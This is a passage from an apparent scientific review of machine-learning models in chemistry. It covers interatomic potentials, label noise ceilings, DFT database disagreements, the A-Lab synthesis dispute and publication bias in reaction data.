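| CHGNet | 0.570 | 0.334 | 8.2% |
| MACE | 1.937 | 0.202 | 3.9% |
| QET | 3.136 | 0.356 | 25.4% |
| TensorNet | 4.976 | 6.392 | 31.3% |

TensorNet and QET resisted compression too weakly, so many of their simulated crystals collapsed. At this pressure, a volume error of one cubic ångström per atom changes PV by 0.94 eV per atom. MACE usually kept the volume roughly right but gave some structures very wrong energies, which is why its mean error is much higher than its median. The starting structures were within about 2% of the correct volume, so relaxing them with any of the five published potentials made the volumes less accurate.

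The clearest evidence about the cause comes from the two versions of Tuga-FF, which share a design and pretraining on OMat24 and perform equally well at ambient pressure. At 150 GPa, the version fine-tuned on additional data that included compressed crystals had less than a third of the other's error, so missing data caused that difference. Overall, De Breuck and colleagues' results support a more mixed explanation than their conclusion that the deficiency lies in coverage rather than architecture. M3GNet, CHGNet, QET and TensorNet all trained on the same data, yet they cover the full 13-fold spread. Even the Tuga-FF version without compressed crystals did far better than any of the five, perhaps because of its design or its much larger set of ordinary crystals.

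After pretraining on OMat24, MACE still had errors of more than 1 eV per atom in 5% of its relaxations at 150 GPa.

### Simulations at finite temperature

In *Dyna-Mat*, Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) ran 17 simulations driven directly by DFT, each lasting about 20 picoseconds, at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 K. They then repeated them with 15 universal potentials. The materials were metals, alloys, perovskites, molecular crystals, and layered sulfides and similar compounds.

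The potentials reproduced the structures well. The structural error is based on how often pairs of atoms occur at each distance, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% corresponds to a gas of independent atoms. The typical error was below 10% even for the oldest potentials, and the best potentials reached 0.9% for gold. Broader training data also improved the vibrations, with the median error in the vibration spectrum falling from about 25% for potentials trained on MPtrj to about 17% for those trained on several large datasets.

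Pressure predictions did not improve in the same way. The median error was 0.82 GPa for the potentials trained on MPtrj, the same for a group trained mostly on OMat24 and related data, and 3.40 GPa for the newest group. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect the stress labels, because the large datasets used DFT settings that were precise enough for energies and forces but perhaps not for stresses. They did not recalculate the labels to check. If they are right, the errors come from the quality of the data rather than from missing structures or the form of the models. One of the newest potentials, MACE-MH-1-OMAT, had the lowest pressure error of all, so the problem is not inherent in learned potentials.

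Much of the newest group's pressure error came from UMA on a single alloy, Pt₃Co. The medium-sized UMA also had a structural error of 21.5% on this alloy, compared with 12.2% for MACE-MP-0, the worst of the older potentials. The simulations used the experimentally measured cell, which was far from equilibrium according to UMA. When the team first relaxed the cell with the small version of UMA, that version's simulation ran at a reasonable pressure. The low average force errors would not have warned a user of this failure.

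### From bulk zirconia to nanowires

When two connected grains of zirconia (ZrO₂) are pulled apart, the material between them thins to a neck and then to an atomically thin wire. Atoms there have far fewer neighbours than atoms in the bulk. *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder, 2026) tested 26 potentials on bulk crystals, slabs, particles, necks and wires. The average root-mean-square force error was about 0.4 eV/Å, and the best potential, Orb-v3, reached 0.197 eV/Å. Bulk structures were generally easier than the others, and necks had the largest force errors. The test excluded every structure with a force above 3 eV/Å, which left out some of the hardest cases.

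Missing data seem to be the main practical cause. Fine-tuning MACE on a growing mixture of all five shapes reduced its force error from about 0.10 to 0.07 eV/Å without any change to its design. The design may account for some of the remaining error. Zirconia is ionic, and electrical forces between distant ions may matter more in a thin wire, but most potentials include only interactions between nearby atoms. Zanineli and colleagues did not test a potential with explicit long-range forces, so they could not isolate this effect.

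Training on OMat24 did not make the potentials reliable for surfaces either. Before fine-tuning, the Orb-v3 version trained on OMat24 had a mean error of 66% in the energies of zirconia surfaces, compared with 16% for MACE-MP, an older potential.

### What works well and what remains unsettled

Phonons, the collective vibrations of a crystal, are now one of the strengths of universal potentials. They depend on how the energy curves around its minimum, and displaced structures give direct information about this curvature. When Kavanagh and colleagues replaced MPtrj with the larger training set, the large NequIP's relative error in thermal conductivity, which depends on phonons, fell from 0.37 to 0.16. Adding OMat24 did little to improve stability predictions, because it mostly contains distorted versions of crystals already in Alexandria and so adds no new chemistry.

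Creed and colleagues also report successful work on the vibrations of graphene and other single-layer materials. They consider it remarkable that MACE-MP-0, trained on crystals near equilibrium, could run stable simulations of liquids and interfaces. Many local arrangements of atoms occur in both crystals and disordered materials, so a liquid may differ less from the training data than it appears to.

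However, a potential that generates realistic structures can still predict their properties poorly. *Amorphous materials as a frontier challenge for universal interatomic potentials* (2026) used universal potentials to generate amorphous carbon. A specialised carbon potential gave these structures stiffness values close to those of its own structures, but the values calculated with the universal potentials bore little relation to the reference. Larger models may help with disordered materials. In *ILMlip*, the force error on amorphous structures was 31% of the spread in the forces for a large model and 19% for a much larger one.

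Creed and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the field most needs more data, better data or better models. They cite a comparison in which potentials trained on about 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or exceeded those trained on OMat24, a dataset 250 times larger. The need to model long-range forces explicitly is also disputed. Models limited to nearby atoms can describe a liquid well but fail on its vapour or on small clusters, yet some short-range models now pass tests that once seemed to require an explicit treatment of electric charge. Migration barriers also remain difficult to predict. The review cites barrier errors of about 0.74 eV from models whose error in the underlying system energy was only 0.008 eV.

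### When fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning works best when the base potential is roughly right and the new data cover everything the simulation will pass through. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that modest amounts of data improved accuracy for solid battery electrolytes, metal defects and several kinds of interface. The softening results help explain this, since part of the error is a shared bias that a few examples can correct.

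In the zirconia study, fine-tuning on wires alone made energy predictions less accurate for several other shapes. Fine-tuning on mixed data improved forces and surface energies, but even then the predicted phonon (vibration) frequencies of the bulk crystal became less accurate. MACE's error rose from 0.79 to 1.65 terahertz, and Orb's from 0.54 to 3.07. Researchers can reduce such losses by including some of the original training data during fine-tuning, but they still need to test the property they intend to calculate.

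When the base potential generates the structures for its own fine-tuning, DFT labels them correctly, but the base potential's bias determines which structures receive labels. Once fine-tuning changes the forces, the atoms can move into arrangements that are missing from the fine-tuning data because the base potential never generated them.

Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of generating fine-tuning data for a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and dissolved cobalt and lithium ions. They started from a version of MACE trained on solid crystals. In the first procedure, this base potential generated all the training structures in five separate simulations. In the second, they ran one simulation in five stages and fine-tuned the potential after each, so the improved potential generated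 the next structures. Both procedures used the same total simulation time and up to 50 labelled structures.

With 50 structures, the root-mean-square energy error on a separate test set was 0.0102 eV per atom for the first procedure and 0.0058 for the second. The second had reached 0.0060 with 21 structures, while the first improved little after its first ten. The test set had only 22 structures, all relaxed with the base potential, and the force errors of the two procedures were almost identical. The difference was larger in simulations, where potentials fine-tuned only on the base potential's structures produced chemical reactions that do not occur in the real liquid, while those fine-tuned in stages ran stably.

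## Errors in the training labels

The tests of potentials counted every difference from DFT as the model's error, but labels from both laboratories and calculations contain errors too. Random errors largely cancel in an average, but they limit how well any model can score. Systematic errors shift labels in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them, and a model that has learned them can score well while being wrong about the real material.

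### The noise ceiling

Chemists usually express solubility as the base-10 logarithm of a concentration, so an error of 0.6 log units is a factor of four. Suppose the true value for a molecule is f, and a laboratory reports y = f + δ, where δ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A model trained on one random set of examples predicts m, and the average prediction over many such training sets would be m̄. The difference between label and prediction then has three parts:

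y − m = δ + (f − m̄) + (m̄ − m).

Squaring this and averaging gives

mean squared error = σ² + (f − m̄)² + Var(m).

The cross terms vanish because δ and m̄ − m both average to zero and the error in a new test label is independent of the model. The second term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average trained model is from the truth. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on which examples were in the training set. Better designs and more data can shrink both, but even a model that predicts f exactly has a mean squared error of σ².

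Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived the corresponding ceiling on R². If the labels have variance s², the best score to expect is

R² ≈ 1 − σ²/s².

If the noise and the labels have standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0, the ceiling on R² is 1 − 0.36/1 = 0.64. If the labels' standard deviation is 2.0 instead, the ceiling rises to 1 − 0.36/4 = 0.91, although the measurements are no better. A mediocre model's score also rises with the spread, so noisy labels and a poor model can both be harder to notice when the labels vary widely. The wider spread does not help a chemist choose between two similar molecules.

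A perfect model can match an experiment better than a second experiment does, because its predictions add no random error of their own. If two laboratories have independent errors of equal size σ, their typical disagreement is √2 σ, about 1.4 times the error a perfect model would show against either. Earlier work assumed that a second experiment was the best possible match, and so set the ceiling lower, at 1 − 2σ²/s². In simulations by Li, Zrimec and colleagues, trained models beat this lower ceiling but not the higher one.

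### Noise in training labels and in test labels

Noise in training labels partly averages out. For example, a model that predicts the mean of 100 measurements of one quantity, each with noise of 0.6, is typically off from the exact value by 0.6/√100 = 0.06. Tested against one new measurement, the same model has an error of about 0.60, so the test doesn't show that the model is ten times as accurate as its labels. Sorkun, Koelman and Er (2020), in *Pushing the limits of solubility prediction via quality-oriented data selection*, call the error against noisy measurements observed performance and the error against exact values actual performance.

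Noisy training labels do more harm when there are few examples, or when a flexible model fits each label exactly and so carries the label's error into predictions for similar inputs. Noisy test labels make it hard to tell good models apart, though they don't make the predictions worse.

Vermeire and Green (2020), in *Transfer learning for solvation free energies*, showed how large the second effect can be. A solvation free energy is the energy change when a molecule moves from a gas into a solvent. Their network had a root-mean-square error of 0.44 kilocalories per mole on random test data. They then set aside 629 combinations of solvent and dissolved molecule for which at least three measurements agreed closely, and retrained the network without them. On this cleaner test set, the error was 0.14 kilocalories per mole. They concluded that most of the original error came from the test labels.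 Some of the improvement may have another cause, since frequently measured molecules are probably also easier to predict.

Cleaning the labels does not always improve a model. Li, Zrimec and colleagues tried to predict the temperature at which an enzyme works best. They estimated the noise at 7.84 °C from repeated measurements, and the labels of their 5,343 enzymes had a spread of 16.32 °C, which gives a ceiling of 0.77 for R². The best model reached only 0.42. Adding the temperature at which the enzyme's source organism grows best raised this to 0.56, even though fewer than 3,000 enzymes had that information. Removing doubtful measurements then raised the ceiling from 0.79 to 0.86 and the model's R² to 0.61. Without the growth temperature, the same cleaning did not help, because the model's main problem was a missing input.

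### Models near or above the ceiling

Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, estimated performance limits for nine common datasets. They added random errors of realistic size to the labels and scored the original labels against the altered ones, as if one set were the predictions of a perfect model. The table compares these limits with the scores of the best models published at the time. For RMSE and MAE, lower is better. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one.

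| Dataset | Measure | Limit set by noise | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to many proteins (CASF 2016) | Correlation | 0.95 | 0.845 |
| Binding to one enzyme (BACE) | RMSE | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| BACE, sorted into active and inactive | AUC | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Lipophilicity | MAE | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Solubility in water (AqSolDB) | MAE | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Passage through a layer of gut cells (Caco-2) | MAE | 0.34 | 0.27 |
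| Passage through an artificial membrane (Rzepiela) | R² | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Yields of one reaction type (Buchwald–Hartwig) | R² | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Measured band gaps | MAE (eV) | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Three models exceeded the limit. A fourth, for reaction yields, exceeded a stricter limit of 0.93, which assumes that the model's own error is as large as the experimental error. The other five had room to improve. The two regression datasets on protein binding show that, for the same noise, a wider range of labels allows a higher correlation. Crusius and colleagues assumed noise of 0.69 log units for both, but the labels cover 9.75 log units in CASF 2016 and 6.0 in BACE, so the highest possible correlation is 0.95 for CASF 2016 and 0.89 for BACE.

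Crusius and colleagues suggest that the models above the limit may be fitting noise, but memorising random errors in the training labels can't explain a high test score, because the test labels contain different random errors. If a score is really above the limit, either the noise estimate is too high or the training and test labels share some of their errors, for example because they come from the same laboratory. Crusius and colleagues say the reported error for the Rzepiela dataset may be too large.

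They also found that a larger dataset doesn't raise the ceiling, though it makes the ceiling easier to estimate. A minority of very noisy labels can lower the ceiling disproportionately. When half the labels had noise of 0.2 and half had 0.05, the ceiling was lower than when all the labels had noise of 0.1. This is because the formula averages the squared noise, which gives the mixed dataset a root-mean-square noise of 0.146.

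### Whether solubility models have reached the noise limit

Noise in solubility measurements limits how accurate a model can be shown to be. Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) argued in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* that current models were close to this limit. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that comes from noise in the data. They trained two networks on BigSolDB, a collection of published solubilities in organic solvents, and tested them on molecules absent from the training data. One network used designed descriptors, and the other learned its representation from the molecular graph. Both had a root-mean-square error of 0.83 log units on one test set, and their errors on a more varied set were 0.95 and 0.99.

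For comparison, published estimates of the disagreement between laboratories range from about 0.5 to 1. Attia and colleagues found 34 solutions in their own data that more than one source had measured, with a root-mean-square disagreement of 0.75. The networks also stopped improving on the first test set after about 5,000 training measurements. The networks' predictions correlated more strongly with each other (0.81) than with the measured values (about 0.65). Attia and colleagues concluded that further progress would be hard to detect without better test data.

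This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 34 solutions involve only eight dissolved substances, and for at least one solution, N-acetylglycine in acetonitrile, the sources differ drastically. If 0.75 is the typical difference between two sources with independent errors of equal size, a perfect model would have an error of about 0.53, not 0.75. The networks' own error would then be √(0.83² − 0.53²) ≈ 0.64, which is larger than the noise. Noisy test labels could explain both the plateau and the strong correlation, but so could anything else the networks have in common. Both learned from the same measurements, and neither received information about the crystal form of the solid.

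Others had already disputed the noise explanation. According to Attia and colleagues, Palmer and Mitchell concluded in 2014, from carefully measured solubilities in water, that the models were the limiting factor. *ADME prediction with KNIME* (2021) came to a similar view after a blind prediction contest.

Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) then estimated much lower noise in *SC3*. They cleaned a newer version of BigSolDB, leaving 101,535 measurements, and selected substance-solvent combinations with at least two independent sources. Because laboratories measure at different temperatures, they fitted a curve of solubility against temperature for each source and averaged the gap between the curves. The average gap over 481 combinations was 0.106 log units, about a sixth of the usual figure of 0.6 to 0.8. The best of 31 models had an error of 0.561, about five times the average gap. They concluded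 that the field is far from the noise limit.

The factor of five compares a mean absolute disagreement (0.106) with a figure based on root-mean-square errors (0.561), which give large errors more weight. The root-mean-square disagreement for the same combinations is 0.182, so the best model's error is about three times as large. The team had also removed sources that disagreed badly with the rest. With those sources included, the root-mean-square disagreement is 0.356 and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

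Even so, the conclusion largely holds. The team measured the error of 0.561 on a test set that excludes the unreliable sources and any combinations whose sources differ by more than 0.5 on average. Where possible, the team used the mean of several sources as the label. The root-mean-square spread of the sources in that same test set is 0.102, so the error is still more than five times the spread. ChemFM, a chemical language model with three billion parameters, also had a higher error where sources agreed to within 0.1 (0.785) than on the full test set (0.714). If noisy test labels caused most of the error, it should have been lower where the sources agreed.

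Adding data did not close the gap in Ramani and colleagues' tests either. They fitted the formula aN^(−b) + c to the error at different training-set sizes N, where c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In every case, c was 0.28 to 0.77 log units above the noise. They attribute this gap to the way the models represent molecules. Pretraining one network on about a million computed solvation energies reduced its error on the same test labels, so noise in those labels had not been limiting its accuracy. The best model overall was an ensemble of decision trees with designed descriptors. This fits the review *Physics-Based Solubility Prediction for Organic Molecules* (2025), which reports no good evidence so far that advanced neural networks have brought a breakthrough in solubility prediction.

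The figure of 0.106 is less certain than the conclusion. It depends on how the team identified duplicate data, since one laboratory's measurements can appear in two publications. The figure would be 0.091 if the team had not merged near-identical curves, and 0.127 if it had used a looser definition of a duplicate. It also excludes some disagreements between measurements. For example, the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid tryptophan should dissolve equally well in ordinary solvents, but their recorded solubilities differ by a median of 0.43 log units over 84 comparisons. Ramani and colleagues left this gap out of the noise estimate because they treated the two forms as different substances. They suspect that different crystal forms or mislabelled samples caused it.

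SC3 also does not fully explain the older range of 0.6 to 0.8. It describes the range as a worst case, but several of the estimates that Attia and colleagues cite are averages, including one of 0.58 over 411 compounds in water. Collections of older measurements in water may be noisier than BigSolDB. *DISSOLVR*, a conference paper from the same year by five of the seven people who worked on SC3, uses the older range. It calls the range an upper bound on the noise, yet also describes errors below it as physically implausible.

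### How far DFT databases disagree

A DFT calculation has almost no random error, because repeating it with the same settings gives the same energy. But different databases use different settings, so their energies differ. Hart and Pursley measured these differences before they scored fourteen universal potentials against the AFLOW database.

For metallic crystals that two databases share, the median difference in formation energy is 5.8 meV per atom between AFLOW and Alexandria, 7.8 between OQMD and Alexandria, and 8.4 between AFLOW and OQMD. A minority of crystals differ far more, which raises the mean to between 16 and 30 meV per atom, even after leaving out differences above 1,000. All three databases use the PBE approximation for the electrons, but they differ in details such as how they treat the inner electrons and how finely they sample the electron waves.

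Part of the gap between a model and a database can come from the energies of the pure elements, since a wrong value for iron shifts the formation energy of every compound that contains iron. To measure this effect, Hart and Pursley fitted one constant per element on 70% of the chemical systems and scored the corrected potentials on the rest. They also scored each potential at the exact atomic positions in AFLOW, before it moved the atoms. The table gives mean errors in meV per atom. The last column compares the potentials, after the element correction alone, with the mean disagreement of 16 meV per atom between AFLOW and Alexandria.

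| Potential | Atoms relaxed by the potential | AFLOW's positions | AFLOW's positions and element correction | Distance from the DFT disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 12.7 | −2.6 |
| eSEN | 25.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 | +2.3 |
| UMA | 28.5 | 17.9 | 13.3 | +4.6 |
| SevenNet-MF | 28.2 | 19.4 | 17.9 | +5.8 |
| GRACE-2L | 29.8 | 21.0 | 20.0 | +7.2 |
| Orb-v3 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 17.8 | +11.6 |
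| MatterSim-5M | 52.0 | 39.4 | 31.6 | +21.3 |
| CHGNet | 126.5 | 101.7 | 60.9 | +54.9 |

The leading model, eqV2, matches AFLOW more closely than Alexandria does. As with the stability scores, that doesn't make it more accurate than DFT. Each database deviates in its own way from a perfectly converged PBE calculation, and the difference between two databases includes both deviations. eqV2's training data included part of Alexandria, but memorisation doesn't explain the result, because a version trained without Alexandria's energies also matched AFLOW more closely than Alexandria does.

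For the best potentials, a difference of a few meV in this test is no longer good evidence that one is better than another. Hart and Pursley point out that testing against another PBE database could plausibly change the order of the four potentials ranked behind eqV2. The older potentials have clear errors of their own, and so do all the potentials on very unstable crystals, where their errors rise by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 while the databases differ no more than usual.

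### Apparent failures of the potentials

Hart and Pursley found three signs of poor models in their first results, but the signs shrank or disappeared when they changed one part of the comparison at a time.

eqV2 initially led eSEN by 7 meV per atom, which made the other potentials look clearly inferior. But eqV2 predicts forces separately from energies, and those forces were almost zero at AFLOW's positions, so its atoms barely moved. The other potentials moved the atoms and picked up additional error on the way. With every potential scored at AFLOW's positions, the lead was 0.4.

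Several potentials also seemed to predict shear stiffness badly, with correlations as low as 0.76. AFLOW had applied a Hubbard U correction, an extra energy term for certain metals, to 78% of the compounds in this test, but the databases behind the potentials' training data don't apply it to most of these compounds. On the roughly 795 structures calculated without the term, correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.98. This does not prove that the term caused the low correlations, because excluding the structures calculated with it also excludes every compound containing any of the 28 elements concerned. CHGNet still underestimated shear stiffness, predicting only 0.48 times AFLOW's values, a clear case of the softening that Deng and colleagues described.

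The third sign was a group of 15,278 structures for which eight potentials agreed closely with one another but not with AFLOW. Correcting the element energies brought 4,419 just under the threshold for a serious disagreement. Alexandria contained 3,794 of the remaining 10,861, and its energy supported the potentials for 83% of those. Training on data related to Alexandria might explain some of this agreement, but the share was still 80% when Hart and Pursley repeated the test with six older potentials, only one of which had trained on any Alexandria data. OQMD contained 322 of the structures and supported the potentials on 93%. Hart and Pursley confirmed 643 errors by the potentials, mostly in compounds of heavy metals such as platinum and iridium. Another 7,067 cases remain unsettled because Alexandria has no matching structure.

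Alexandria has faulty labels as well. Hart and Pursley identified 426, and in 362 of them the calculation had missed a magnetic state that AFLOW found. The potentials make similar errors with pure elements. MACE-MPA, for instance, underestimated the energy of iron in a diamond-like arrangement by 0.94 eV per atom, and the simulated crystal shrank by 30%. Because the lowest energy for an element serves as its reference, this one structure made the formation energy of every iron compound wrong. Removing the structure cut the potential's average error over the whole benchmark from 48.2 to 33.0 meV per atom.

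### Errors that averaging does not remove

Suppose every label has the same systematic error b, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n labels then has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/n. With b = 0.3 and σ = 0.6, averaging a hundred labels gives a root-mean-square error of 0.306, nearly all of it from b. Comparing results from different laboratories does not reveal b, because it cancels when one result is subtracted from another. Close agreement shows that the results are reproducible, but they can all still be wrong by b.

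Solubility errors are often systematic. Attia and colleagues explain that chemists often isolate a solid in a disordered, water-containing or impure form instead of as its most stable pure crystal. A less stable form of the same substance dissolves more readily, so even careful measurements on it consistently overestimate the stable crystal's solubility.

The PBE databases also share a systematic error. Their formation energies typically differ from one another by only 6 to 8 meV per atom, but from experimental values by 50 to 100 meV per atom.

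Vermeire and Green measured separately how limited training data and inaccurate labels contribute to errors in predicted solvation energies. As they increased the number of computed training examples from a thousand to a million, the network's mean error against new calculations fell from 0.95 to 0.05 kilocalories per mole. Its error against experiment was still 0.47, because the calculations differed from experiment by 0.40 on average. Training the network further on measurements reduced its error against experiment to 0.21.

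Training the network on the calculations first made a small set of measurements much more useful. With 91 measurements, its root-mean-square error was 0.76, compared with 2.64 for a network trained on those measurements alone. The correction did not carry over to every new case. When Vermeire and Green left out all measurements in water, training on measurements in the other solvents did not improve predictions for water, and the root-mean-square error rose from 1.24 to 1.31.

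### Calculations on the wrong structure

A calculation can also be accurate for a structure that doesn't exist. Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, and chemists search databases of them for materials that store or separate gases. Many of the structures come from X-ray diffraction, which barely detects hydrogen atoms, and software then removes the solvent from the pores. The resulting structure can lack hydrogen atoms or a charged ion that belongs to the material. In *High Structural Error Rates in "Computation-Ready" MOF Databases Discovered by Checking Metal Oxidation States*, White, Gibaldi and colleagues (2025) checked 14 databases for structures in which a metal atom would need an impossible charge. In most of the databases, more than 40% of the structures appeared to be faulty. Two DFT programs given the same faulty structure can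 agree closely, so comparing their results would not expose the mistake.

Databases often represent disordered crystals with ordered structures, which causes a less obvious mismatch because heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of sites equally, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making ceramics, that is 0.076 eV per site, or 0.019 eV per atom if a quarter of the atoms take part. Differences of that size often decide which phase is stable, so a compound that is stable and ordered in a calculation at zero temperature may be disordered when it is made in a furnace.

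### The dispute over the A-Lab

The best-known argument about such a mismatch concerns the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots there mix powders, heat them and record X-ray diffraction patterns of the products. Software chooses the recipes using models trained on the published literature, which mostly omits failed attempts. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from stability calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Nobody had measured diffraction patterns for them, so the team simulated the patterns from the computed, ordered structures. Machine-learning models identified the products by comparing their measured patterns with the simulated ones, and an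 automated fitting procedure checked the result.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the targets. An ordered crystal and its disordered counterpart often share their strongest diffraction peaks. The ordered crystal has additional peaks, but these can be very weak if its elements scatter X-rays similarly. An automated fit can therefore identify a product as the ordered compound from the strong peaks alone, without evidence of order. Leeman and colleagues also found that automated fitting in general was not yet reliable enough for this work.

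Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. He accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better than the software had, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics' objection to the discoveries applies even if the robots worked well. If the critics are right about the disorder, the robots often made a real material but the software mislabelled it. A model trained on those results would learn that these recipes can produce the ordered compounds.

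## Reaction and synthesis data shaped by what chemists chose to try and publish

A model can fail even when every label is right if its training examples are an unrepresentative selection of the experiments people could have run. When chemists need to make a compound, they usually start with reagents that have worked before, either for them or in a published paper. If an attempt fails, they adjust it and try again, then publish the version that works. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, put the number of attempts behind a typical published recipe for an inorganic material at 10 to 30. Published recipes also omit details that nobody thought important. Chemists told Sun and David that oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer, and that calcium carbonate can crystallise differently in a metal container than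 in a plastic one.

### What a record without failures leaves out

Suppose a laboratory tries the same kind of reaction eight times and publishes only the attempts that give the product. The attempts in the table are invented.

| Attempt | Solvent | Temperature | Product formed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dioxane | 90 °C | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Dioxane | 90 °C | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Dioxane | 90 °C | Yes | Yes |
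| 4 | Dioxane | 90 °C | No | No |
| 5 | Dioxane | 25 °C | No | No |
| 6 | Dioxane | 25 °C | No | No |
| 7 | Butanol | 90 °C | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Butanol | 25 °C | Yes | Yes |

In the full notebook, three of the six attempts with dioxane worked, as did both attempts with butanol. Four of the five attempts at 90 °C worked, but only one of the three at 25 °C. Every published attempt worked, so the published rows show neither difference, and a model that always predicts success fits them perfectly. Nobody can tell from those rows whether dioxane fails at 25 °C or was never tried at that temperature. *Rolling the dice again*, in which a group of synthetic chemists look back on their own work, makes the same point about models trained on reactions that nearly all succeed.

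The published rows still show how often each solvent appears. This count is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, which is 6 × ½ = 3 for dioxane and 2 × 1 = 2 for butanol. A model trained to predict the solvent in the published record would recommend dioxane, although butanol had the higher success rate in the notebook. Such a model mostly learns chemists' preferences whenever those preferences vary more than the success rates do.

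Real databases are skewed in the same direction. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* examined a popular reaction that joins a nitrogen atom to a ring of carbon atoms. It found that reported yields (the amount of product as a percentage of the most the starting materials could give) are skewed towards high values in both patents and papers. Part of the skew may arise because chemists kept improving reactions that began with poor yields.

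Selection does less damage when models predict which product forms. A published success correctly shows the product, which depends largely on the structures of the starting molecules, and the record contains those structures. *Challenging reaction prediction models* reports that the best models include the right product in their top five predictions more than 95% of the time on common benchmarks, although their accuracy drops on reactions from documents not used in training.

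### Suzuki couplings and the popularity baseline

In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues asked which conditions a chemist should use for a Suzuki coupling. In this reaction, a palladium catalyst joins two ring-shaped fragments, one carrying a bromine atom and the other a boronic acid group. From Reaxys, a commercial database of published chemistry, they collected 16,748 couplings in which at least one ring contained an atom other than carbon. They excluded patents and records without a yield.

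Each coupling also needs a base and a solvent. The team sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents into either six broad classes or thirteen finer ones, then trained networks to rank the classes for each pair of starting molecules. For comparison, they used a popularity baseline that ranks the classes from most to least common, regardless of the molecules. The table shows how often the class the chemists had used was ranked first or in the top three.

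| Prediction | Popularity, first choice | Best network, first choice | Popularity, first three | Best network, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (7 classes) | 76.8% | 80.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Solvent (6 classes) | 29.8% | 51.7% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Solvent (13 classes) | 29.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 67.0% |
| Base and solvent together | 25.1% | 39.6% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Beker and colleagues concluded that the models were not significantly better than choosing the most popular option. That is fair for the bases, but too strong for the first choice of solvent, where the best network was 22 percentage points ahead. However, a correct prediction shows only that the network matched what the chemists did. It could have learned that certain laboratories work on certain molecules and favour certain solvents, without learning which solvent works best.

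More elaborate methods did not help. The team tried a graph network, a representation borrowed from language processing, and a statistical correction for the possibility that an unreported solvent was never tested. On the six solvent classes, the top predictions of these three methods were correct 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 46% for a plain network using fingerprints.

The team then trained networks to predict the yield under each set of conditions, in order to pick the conditions with the highest predicted yield. The networks' average error was about 16 percentage points, no better than the 16.3 points from always guessing the average yield, 77%. Their predictions also barely changed with the conditions, usually differing by 5 to 10 points between the best and worst, whereas real yields differed by 20 to 30. The conditions they ranked first matched the published ones in less than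 8% of cases, compared with 25.1% for choosing the most popular conditions.

The most direct check used the 316 pairs of reactions in Reaxys in which chemists had joined the same two molecules under different conditions and reported yields more than 10 percentage points apart. The more popular conditions gave the higher yield in 43.7% of pairs. Three previously published models picked the higher-yielding conditions in 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of pairs, and random guessing would be right in about 50%. Because the test scores models on which conditions worked better, imitating chemists' choices doesn't improve a model's score. The pairs may be unusual, since someone had to publish both results, but they support the team's main conclusion better than the ranking scores do.

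Predicting chemists' choices can still help a laboratory that wants a sensible first attempt. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca. About 90% of the time, the models' top three suggestions included the chemicals the chemists had used. But the models needed regular retraining because the chemists' preferences changed. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but molecules react the same way every year, so the models had partly learned the practice of a particular period.

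### Whether popular choices work better

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested whether chemists had settled on the reagents that work best, which would make popularity a reasonable guide. They studied metal oxides that crystallise around an amine, a small nitrogen-containing molecule. The main database of such structures held 5,010 compounds, made with 415 amines. The most popular 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the compounds.

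The team at Haverford College bought 55 amines, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare or absent from the database. The two groups did not differ significantly in price. For each amine, the team ran ten reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, within physical limits. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment gave no sign that popular amines work better.

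Chemists' choices of conditions were just as narrow. The group's notebooks recorded 557 attempts by three students over three years to make vanadium borates, one family of these compounds. Almost all were at pH 8, the value in the first published report, although the random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH.

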